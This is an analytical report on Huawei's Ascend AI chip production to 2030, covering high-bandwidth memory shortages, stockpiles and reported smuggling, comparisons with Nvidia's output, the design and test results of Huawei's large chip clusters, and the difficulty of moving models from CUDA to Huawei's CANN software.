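Prices are also evidence of the shortage. In September 2026, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributed sharp price increases at Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers to the soaring cost of HBM. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). A 950PR card cost a little over 80,000 yuan, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). The two cards use the same logic dies, so most of the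 difference of about $25,000 probably reflects the cost of the memory and the premium buyers will pay for it.

At $37,000 instead of the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed, a 950DT offers about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

### Stockpiled memory in the Ascend 910C

A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and Samsung or SK Hynix memory, which is the clearest sign of how much Huawei has depended on foreign parts. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

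Most of China's imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrived just before the US controls took effect. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

Epoch AI estimates how many memory stacks Huawei had left in 2026 by subtracting the number used from the number received. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, each holding 16 GB. It then counts about 300,000 910B chips, which use four stacks each, and 610,000 910C chips, which use eight. Allowing for the 20% of packages that fail, those chips used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

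Epoch AI gets from 280,000 to 430,000 by assuming that Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved some of its stockpile for the next year. Huawei has few other uses for this stockpiled memory. Most of it is HBM2E, an older generation that is too small and slow for the 950DT, so Huawei is likely to keep making the 910C until the stockpile runs out.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly uncertain and speculative". The estimate is based on the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that have allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI treats their revenue above a normal level as income from smuggling, converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of that memory to Huawei. This memory accounts for the 150,000 extra 910Cs and another 80,000 950DTs, which together make up about 18% of Huawei's computing power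 in the 2026 estimate.

Unusual revenue can have innocent causes, and Patel and colleagues believed by September 2025 that this trade had stopped. Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte is another weak point. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 GB, the new price is between $110 and $170 per gigabyte. Epoch AI's figure fits the old price, but at the new one the same revenue would buy only about a tenth as much memory.

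Stan also describes one of the routes. US rules ban the export of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have memory attached to processors too weak for data centres, ship the packages to Hong Kong and have couriers carry them into mainland China. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. People in the industry gave Wang and colleagues similar accounts, in which intermediaries in third countries shipped partly assembled modules and Chinese firms recovered the HBM from them.

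None of these accounts gives the amount of memory smuggled. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If that is right, Huawei will still depend on smuggling in 2027. The memory would also be expensive. A 960DT has 288 GB, and eight 36 GB stacks at $4,000 each would cost $32,000.

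### The Ascend 950PR and cheaper memory

Huawei's most effective response to the shortage has been to design a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses LPDDR-like memory, which is easier to get because CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's evidence includes a purported photograph of the chip, which shows two logic dies in the middle and what look like input and output dies on either side. The large modules above and below seem to be memory, but they are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT may also have designed a special type of memory for Huawei.

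Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the 950DT and decode by selling the 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, for prefill. A large inference service has plenty of prefill to do. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fall by half in units and by 43% in computing power. The 950PR is still a poor substitute for a chip with HBM in decode, so Patel and colleagues were partly right when they wrote a year earlier that cheaper memory was unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

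Cheaper memory isn't plentiful either. Guancha reports that the 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September, while the 910C's rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, a smaller percentage increase. All kinds of DRAM were short in 2026, so Huawei had to compete with makers of phones and ordinary servers for CXMT's output.

Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap of more chips with cheap memory. Huawei has since added the 960PR, which will have a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth and probably also uses cheap memory. Every million 960PRs would add about 1 million H100 equivalents, as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with all its Chinese HBM in 2028.

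### How much HBM China really makes

Reports from 2026 suggest that 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too many. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described CXMT's HBM as still in early verification. Korean industry sources later thought CXMT was unlikely to mass-produce HBM3 that year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. By August CXMT had begun making HBM3E, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters' sources said in late October that limited production would begin within two months. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests.

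Downing (2026) reported on 25 November in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. That is hard to reconcile with 240,000 chips, which would need nearly a million working stacks. But Huawei was already shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, the 950DT uses a proprietary memory called HiZQ 2.0 instead of standard HBM3. Outsiders who look only for CXMT's standard products could therefore miss this memory.

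Epoch AI's 200-fold estimate of the gap on Chinese HBM alone is much less certain than its roughly 25-fold estimate of the overall gap, because it is more sensitive to how much Chinese HBM Huawei gets. If Huawei gets only half as much as Epoch AI assumes, the gap on Chinese HBM alone doubles to nearly 400 times, while the overall gap increases from 26 times to 28.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry its HBM production. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM and earns a higher margin. About 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025 came from ordinary memory, and HBM does not appear in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to push more of CXMT's capacity into HBM anyway.

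The supply of HBM could therefore be much higher or lower than expected. CXMT will have about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, so HBM's 30,000 would be less than 9% of them. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a much less authoritative source, says that CXMT is moving about 60,000 to HBM. If Beijing insisted on such a shift, Huawei's HBM supply could double, although CXMT would have to install extra equipment and learn to use it.

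### Rival Chinese chip designers

Huawei must share Chinese HBM with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and other companies that design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

Huawei may get less than that, because other Chinese companies' AI chips need HBM too. Cambricon's new 690 chip carries 196 GB of HBM3, according to a brokerage report that Guancha cites, about twice as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. If Cambricon made 100,000 690s with Chinese memory, the chips would use nearly as much HBM as Epoch AI assigns to Huawei from all Chinese sources in 2026. Alibaba's cloud business owns almost 4% of CXMT and is one of its most important customers, so CXMT has a reason to supply memory for Alibaba's own chips.

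These companies already have a large part of the market. TrendForce expects chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to take 23% of China's AI server market in 2026, and chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers to take 56% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller supplier, doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips in 2026, according to Guancha. The shortage hurts Huawei's rivals too. Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

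If Huawei received 50% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 instead of 75%, it could make about 170,000 chips with Chinese HBM, down from 240,000. China's total AI chip output would fall much less, because the memory would go into other Chinese AI chips. Huawei's gap with Nvidia is therefore larger than the Chinese chip industry's, and the difference will grow if Huawei's Chinese rivals do well.

### Other estimates for 2026

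Forecasts of Huawei's output have varied widely:

| Estimate | Made in | Ascend output in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | not given |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | 1 million chips | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million chips | 4% to 5% |
| Epoch AI, all memory | September 2026 | 1.5 million chips | under 4% |

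McGuire's estimate is the most useful check because it does not depend on Epoch AI's model of memory supply. McGuire assumed numbers of chips, starting from the high end of public estimates for 2025, and doubled them for the high case. Epoch AI's total falls halfway between McGuire's two cases, and Nvidia is roughly 20 to 40 times ahead in all three.

Patel and colleagues forecast almost the same number of chips with Chinese HBM as Epoch AI's 240,000, partly by coincidence. They expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks and Huawei to put eight in each 910C. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get about half as many stacks and put four in each 950DT. The 910C is faster than the 950DT when measured in H100e, so Patel and colleagues' forecast implies nearly twice as much computing power from Chinese HBM as Epoch AI's does.

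They also expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, which would limit Huawei to fewer than a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI's total is higher because it thinks some memory was left over and because it counts the 950PR.

Huawei's own plans seem to have grown. In 2025, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the company aimed to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies are enough for only about 800,000 chips.

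Even estimates of past output can be far off. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascends that year, and the US Commerce Department had put China's total at 200,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000. If the 2026 figure is off by a factor of two in either direction, the true gap could be as small as 13 times or as large as 50 times.

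### Forecasts to 2028

Epoch AI expects that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would rise from about 120,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's would rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million, so the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would fall from nearly 200 to about 100. Epoch AI says the ratio would stay above 20 even at the extremes of the uncertainty range.

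Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM that each company has and the computing power that it pairs with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap narrows because CXMT and XMC start with almost no HBM output. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to grow from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. With 65% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, Huawei would have about 9%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 44% of the world's HBM, only about five times as much. Lower Chinese yields and the delay between wafer and chip presumably account for the rest of the gap.

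Nvidia will move to Rubin Ultra, which does far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory than the company's current chips. By 2028 the low speed of Huawei's chips will matter almost as much as the shortage of memory for them. Extra HBM will then help Huawei less than it would today.

Part of this shift is Huawei's choice. The 960DT will have three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT but only twice the 8-bit speed, so Huawei's computing power per gigabyte will fall by a third. If Huawei put 144 GB in each 960 instead of 288, the same HBM would be enough for twice as many chips, and the gap in computing power would halve to about 50 times. SMIC would have to make twice as many logic dies, and Patel and colleagues' capacity estimates suggest it could. But the chips would be worse at decode and at running large models.

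By total memory bandwidth, Huawei would make more progress. Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow from 71 times to 32.

Smuggling HBM on any realistic scale wouldn't bring Huawei's output close to Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would then reach about 11 million H100e, only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and more than $300 billion at the price the Shenzhen broker quoted.

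### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese factories will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e.

Epoch AI compares this with its forecast for Nvidia in 2028 and finds that Huawei would make 12% to 18% as much. The comparison deliberately favours Huawei, because it leaves out Nvidia's growth from 2028 to 2030. Nvidia's output roughly doubles each year in Epoch AI's forecast to 2028. If that continued, Nvidia would produce about 400 million H100e in 2030, and Huawei would make 3% to 5% as much.

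Two million wafers is also more than most analysts expect. Some estimates put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million a month by the end of 2030. But forecasts for CXMT have risen quickly. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the company to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028.

In this case, the supply of logic dies may limit production more than memory does. Epoch AI assumes all of Huawei's chips in 2030 are Ascend 980s with a 4-bit speed of 16 PFLOPS. If their 8-bit speed is half of that, 12 to 18 million H100e would be 3 to 4.5 million chips, each with about eight times the 8-bit speed of a 950. If Huawei gets that speed from denser transistors and more silicon, SMIC would need a capacity of 30,000 to 120,000 wafers a month for Ascends alone, depending on its yields. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC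 to have a capacity of 80,000 wafers a month for all its advanced chips in 2027.

Huawei's revised roadmap makes the estimate even less certain. It puts the 980's 4-bit speed well above Epoch AI's assumption, but H100-equivalents (H100e) depend on 8-bit speed, which Huawei is improving more slowly. Huawei could therefore produce less than 12 million H100e in 2030 and still have more 4-bit computing power than Epoch AI assumed.

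## How well Ascend chips work in large systems

Huawei's best technical answer to Nvidia's faster chips is to connect a larger number of its own, so that together they can match Nvidia's. Eric Xu said that only "super nodes and clusters" could overcome the limits of China's chip manufacturing, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). World Energy reports that Xu also said UnifiedBus, Huawei's technology for linking chips, lets more than 10,000 of them "work like one machine".

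Huawei's tests support the argument for systems of a few hundred chips. For systems of thousands, Huawei has so far offered mostly specifications.

### Scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links so fast that software can treat them almost as a single machine. Chips in different domains communicate over a slower network. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, for example, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the other chips in its rack but only 100 GB/s to chips outside the rack, according to Epoch AI.

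Some ways of dividing a model among chips need the faster links. In tensor parallelism, for example, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer and must combine their partial results before they can continue. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. With eight chips processing 8,192 tokens, each chip needs 235 to 470 GB/s to exchange results within one or two milliseconds, so the 100 GB/s network between racks would be too slow.

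The table compares the two companies' domains. Total speed is the number of chips times each chip's peak 8-bit speed, in exaflops (thousands of petaflops). Bandwidth is the rate at which each chip can send data. Huawei advertises bandwidth figures twice as high, such as the 2 TB/s that Forrester lists for the Ascend 950, apparently because it counts both directions.

| System | Chips | 8-bit speed (exaflops) | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Network | Timing |
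|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.58 | 0.4 | Full speed between all chips, optical between racks | On sale |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 8.2 | 1.0 | Layered, largely optical | Late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 31 | 1.1 | Layered, largely optical | Late 2027 (2025 plan) |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.32 | 0.9 | Full speed between all chips, copper | On sale |
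| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.26 | 1.8 | Full speed between all chips, copper | Late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | about 11 | 1.8 | Two layers of switches, copper and optical | 2028 |

On paper, the Atlas 950 is 6.5 times as fast as a Rubin rack, but it uses 114 times as many chips. Huawei claims 6.7 times the computing power, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*, presumably against the same rack. Seven Rubin racks, with 504 chips in total, would have a higher combined speed than the Atlas 950's 8,192 Ascends, although they would not form a single domain.

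Large domains also don't ease Huawei's supply problem. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 full-sized Atlas 950s. Together, those would have the peak speed of about 250 Rubin racks.

Huawei's lead in the speed of a single domain may not last either. In September 2026, it announced the Atlas 960E, with 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops in FP8 (Huawei, 2026). It is unclear whether this replaces the 15,488-chip Atlas 960. If it does, Nvidia's 576-chip system would be faster than the 960E when it arrives in 2028. Epoch AI says Nvidia could then connect 1,152 chips with the Feynman generation.

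### Full-speed and layered networks

CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip racks have non-blocking networks, in which all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei does this. The system has 48 servers with eight Ascends each. Every server contains seven switch chips, and each of these is linked to 16 further switches, which have one port for each server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer.

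Networking the chips takes a lot of hardware. According to that description, CloudMatrix has 448 switch chips for 384 Ascends, and four of its 16 racks hold only switches. A 48-port switch can connect at most 48 servers, so a bigger network needs another layer of switches and more optical links to connect them.

Huawei drops the non-blocking design in its 8,192-chip SuperPoD. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but chips in different groups communicate over links they share with thousands of other chips.

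The 1 TB/s in Huawei's specification is therefore the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, not a guaranteed rate between any two chips. For example, if every chip sent data equally to all the others, seven-eighths of the traffic would have to leave its 1,024-chip group. If the links out of each group could carry only a quarter of the data its chips can send, each chip could sustain just under 0.3 TB/s, which is slower than CloudMatrix's 0.4 TB/s.

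The one-quarter figure is hypothetical, because Huawei has not published the real one. Engineers would want to know the bisection bandwidth, which is the total capacity of the links between two halves of the machine, and the bandwidth between pairs of chips at different distances. Epoch AI says Huawei publishes neither.

Even in this example, distant Ascends would exchange data nearly three times as fast as Blackwell chips in different racks. That is an advantage for jobs in which thousands of chips must exchange data frequently. But Nvidia's chips need to send data outside their rack less often. In FP8, 72 Rubin chips have the same combined peak speed as 1,260 Ascend 950s, which is more chips than one of Huawei's 1,024-chip groups holds. A job that fits in one Nvidia rack could therefore have to send data across the most congested layer of a SuperPoD.

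### Workloads that suit large domains

Xu and colleagues approximate the time for an exchange of data as follows:

communication time ≈ rounds × delay per round + data sent ÷ bandwidth

Bandwidth matters most in training and prefill, which move large blocks of data. Decode makes frequent, small transfers, so the delay of each transfer matters more. In Xu and colleagues' example, chips sharing the layers of Llama 3.1 405B must exchange results 252 times for every token. If a token takes 10 to 25 milliseconds and a tenth of that is allowed for communication, each exchange must finish within 4 to 10 microseconds.

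Huawei says UnifiedBus has a delay of 2.1 microseconds, so an exchange between chips that takes several rounds could use up all the time allowed. Splitting every layer across hundreds of Ascends would therefore be a poor way to make up for their slower speed.

Mixture-of-experts models suit large domains better. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 256 experts per layer and picks eight for each token, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. An operator can spread the experts over many chips. Each chip then reads fewer weights from memory and can apply them to tokens from many users at once.

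Spreading experts across chips increases network traffic, because each token's data must travel to its experts and back. Xu and colleagues calculate that a chip sending out 512 tokens moves about 117 MB, which requires 117 GB/s to finish in a millisecond or 235 GB/s to finish in half a millisecond. CloudMatrix's specified bandwidth is high enough for this, but a 100 GB/s network would be too slow.

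Epoch AI also cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are two bytes long, which would make the bandwidth of each link less important. Even if that share of messages is correct, it is a poor measure of the volume of data. In DeepSeek's model, one token's data takes up about 14 kilobytes in a 16-bit format.

Today's models may not need thousands of chips in one domain. When DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 is based, it spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, which would fit in a single rack from either company. A full copy of the model took up 1,024 chips, but DeepSeek got from 64 to 1,024 by putting different layers on different groups of chips, which requires much less communication than spreading out the experts.

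Huawei is aiming at models with 10 trillion parameters. Xu and colleagues assume that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so such a model would need 160 TB, not counting working data. That is the memory of about eight Rubin racks or 1,100 Ascend 950DTs. A SuperPoD could hold it all in one domain, but Nvidia's customers would have to spread it over several racks until the larger systems arrive. How much this helps Huawei depends on how much of the traffic developers can keep inside a rack.

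Large domains also leave a smaller fraction of their chips unused when many customers share a domain. In a simulation based on Huawei's production records, with jobs averaging about ten chips, Zuo and colleagues could allocate more than 94% of the chips in a 384-chip system, compared with less than 91% in a 224-chip system.

### Huawei's tests of CloudMatrix 384

The most detailed measurements come from Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that helped to optimise the software for the test. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of a CloudMatrix's 384 chips, with 96 for prefill and 160 for decode, and compared their results with figures others had published for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. SGLang, in the table, is an open-source program for serving models.

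| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 with SGLang | H800, DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, ordinary conditions | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prefill, work shared evenly among experts | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode, about 50 ms per token | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 to 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's throughput in all three rows, a good result for a chip with only about three-quarters of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. The prefill figure of 6,688 in Huawei's abstract is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load, so 5,655 is the fairer number.

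The result also shows that the 910C's lack of FP8 matters less for inference than its specifications suggest. The chip can perform about 1.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), nearly twice its FP16 speed. Zuo and colleagues converted the model to INT8, and its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service.

"Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384" concludes that CloudMatrix uses its computing power more efficiently than Nvidia's systems. This seems right for prefill. A token takes roughly two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, so 5,655 tokens per second is about 28% of the 910C's peak speed. The same calculation gives 24% for the H100. The claim is weaker for decode, which depends more on memory bandwidth, because the 910C has about 96% of the H100's bandwidth but produced only 89% as many tokens.

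Several tests show that the fast network helps. Prefill ran up to 1.52 times as fast when chips fetched stored results over UnifiedBus instead of the ordinary data-centre network. Processing two batches at once, so that one computes while the other communicates, raised decode throughput by only 6% to 9%, compared with the 35% that SGLang's developers reported on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the Ascend chips spending less time waiting for data.

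However, the network did not reach its rated speed. With experts on 256 dies (each 910C has two), each die sent tokens to them at 54 GB/s and collected the results at 103 GB/s, although its share of the chip's bandwidth is about 200 GB/s. The H800s reached only about 40 GB/s, but that was some 80% of their slower network's capacity. Zuo and colleagues call the decline in speed at larger scale a bottleneck that they still have to fix.

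The comparison with Nvidia has other limits. Nobody ran the two companies' systems side by side, and the decode tests for SGLang and CloudMatrix both assume that the model guesses an extra token correctly 70% of the time. When Huawei required faster responses, with a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, throughput fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip.

More importantly, the H100s and H800s were in eight-chip servers connected by a slower network. Nvidia's 72-chip racks remove much of that disadvantage. In the SemiAnalysis test, such a rack reached 9,228 tokens per second per chip with the better of two programs. The conditions may have differed too much to compare that figure directly with Huawei's 1,943, but it shows how quickly the Nvidia results in Huawei's paper became outdated.

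Sales offer some outside evidence that CloudMatrix works, because customers would probably not keep buying a system that failed at ordinary work, though many had few alternatives. Huawei (2025) said it had shipped more than 300 of the systems, which it also sells as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all are full-sized, they contain 384,000 chips, roughly a third of the 910Cs that Epoch AI's estimates imply Huawei will have made by the end of 2026.

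Even so, Xu and colleagues, two of whom work for Huawei, describe UnifiedBus's production use as "vendor-reported" but list Nvidia's and Google's links simply as deployed.

### Power and failures

A large domain uses more power for communication. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) says that copper links lose too much signal beyond about a metre. Huawei therefore needs optical links between racks, which use energy to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia avoids most of this energy use by keeping its fastest links inside one rack.

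Huawei's figures for the Atlas 960E give an idea of how much power a network with plug-in optical modules uses. The Atlas 960E instead places optical converters close to the chips. Huawei says 5,500 of these converters replace 48,000 modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 Ascend chips, so a network with plug-in modules would have used at least that much per chip.

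The Ascends themselves probably also use more energy per operation than Nvidia's chips because their manufacturing process is older. Zuo and colleagues compare throughput with peak speed, a comparison that leaves out electricity, so a CloudMatrix could do well in their tests and still be expensive to run. Nvidia's energy efficiency is also improving quickly. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

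Failures also become more frequent as systems grow. 陶 notes that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. At the same rate per chip, a CloudMatrix would stop about once every five days and an 8,192-chip SuperPoD four times a day. Ascend systems could fail more or less often. Eric Xu says UnifiedBus is 100 times as reliable as ordinary optical links, but chips and memory can fail as well.

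Huawei's cloud service for the Ascend 950 is designed to keep a training run going for 40 days and to recover from a failure within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). If a run failed four times a day, 10-minute recoveries would take up about 3% of the running time, plus any time spent repeating lost work.

Huawei promises that the Atlas 960E will be available 99.8% of the time, which allows less than three minutes of downtime a day. At Meta's failure rate, 4,096 chips would stop twice a day and lose up to 20 minutes. Either Huawei expects far fewer failures or faster recovery, or it counts the system as available while a job restarts.

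### Whether the Atlas 950 SuperPoD has shipped

Huawei has delivered Ascend 950 systems, but the largest one described in reports from 2026 has 1,024 chips. Huawei showed a machine of that size in Shanghai in July. It filled 16 cabinets and had 1 exaflop of FP8 computing power. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) gives the same figure for computing power. The full version would have 128 racks of Ascend chips and occupy about 1,000 square metres.

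In September Huawei said that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, according to TechNode, whose account doesn't give their size. That month Huawei and a local branch of China Telecom also launched a cluster in Shanghai that can hold up to 1,024 Ascend 950DT chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Another cluster began operating in the southern city of Shantou in November.

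The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan. Even if all of that went on 950DT cards, it would buy fewer than 4,000 at the September price of more than 250,000 yuan each, or about 6,000 at the lowest price implied for two months earlier. So this cluster cannot be a full SuperPoD either.

Huawei's deadline for the 8,192-chip version is the end of 2026, so it is not yet late. A 1,024-chip system is already large, but it does not use the top layer of the network, which connects the eight groups and is where congestion is most likely. A much larger test may come from DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ServerNews. That would be enough for 19 full SuperPoDs, if DeepSeek connects them that way.

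## Software and the record of training models on Ascend

DeepSeek will need software that can keep those 160,000 chips busy. Software is the hardest part of Nvidia's lead to measure because no company publishes a specification for it. Outsiders have to judge it by how quickly new models run on Ascend, how much work it takes to run them well, and which large training runs developers have completed.

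### What the ecosystem consists of

Developers usually write an AI model in a framework such as PyTorch, which supplies common operations like matrix multiplication. When the model runs, the framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program written for one type of chip. A compiler turns kernels into machine instructions, and a communication library moves results between chips. Profilers show how long each part of the program takes, and debuggers help engineers find the cause of wrong results.

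Nvidia provides CUDA for writing kernels, a library of tuned kernels (cuDNN) and a communication library (NCCL). Huawei's CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) provides the same kinds of tools, including its own communication library, HCCL. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) points out that developers heavily optimised PyTorch and other popular tools for CUDA, and that a generation of developers learned to work with it. Switching to CANN therefore requires retraining people as well as rewriting code.

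A large community of users makes software bugs less disruptive, as an episode from April 2026 illustrates. When DeepSeek released its V4 model, Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, could not run the larger version, V4-Pro, because one kernel accepted only data 4,096 numbers wide and V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the kernel, so the program ran but produced nonsense without warning. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that the fault took more than a week to trace. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, wrote the fix. Most Nvidia users barely noticed, because two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, had worked from the first day. An Ascend user who meets such a bug has fewer alternative programs and fewer other people looking for the cause.

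The same tests suggest how fast weak software can improve. On the first day, V4-Pro produced only one or two tokens per second for each user on AMD's MI355X chip. Within a month, AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than a hundredfold on the same hardware, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose code with proper kernels. Such large gains are possible because the starting point is very low, and they slow down once the obvious problems are fixed.

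### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Moving a model with a standard design to Ascend can be easy. According to BestHub, a site for programmers, it can take as few as three changes to the code, starting with an import of torch_npu, Huawei's adapter for PyTorch. Huawei also offers MindSpeed, a version of the widely used training program Megatron-LM adapted to Ascend. Code can also be moved from Ascend to GPUs. The training code for *Long-VITA* (2025), a model that handles text, images and video, was first written with MindSpeed and later transferred to GPUs.

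Moving a model to Ascend becomes hard when it uses operations for which CANN has no fast kernel. DeepSeek's models contain many of these. V4 has two new kinds of attention, the step in which a model determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one. DeepSeek also wrote custom kernels for every operation so that a result would not depend on how many requests a chip was handling. Engineers moving such a model have to rewrite each kernel, check that its outputs match the original's and then tune it, which includes choosing how to split the data into blocks that fit the chip's small internal memories.

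Ascend makes this harder because it has separate cores for matrix arithmetic and for vector work, such as adding up or rescaling long rows of numbers. Each type of core can run its own code. The programmer has to divide the job between them and keep both supplied with data.

Ascend chips before the 950 also used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction acts on a whole block of numbers. CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). The programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the hardware runs thousands of copies, each of which can fetch data from a different address or take a different branch. Epoch AI says SIMD makes efficient use of silicon but is difficult to program and incompatible with code written for Nvidia's chips.

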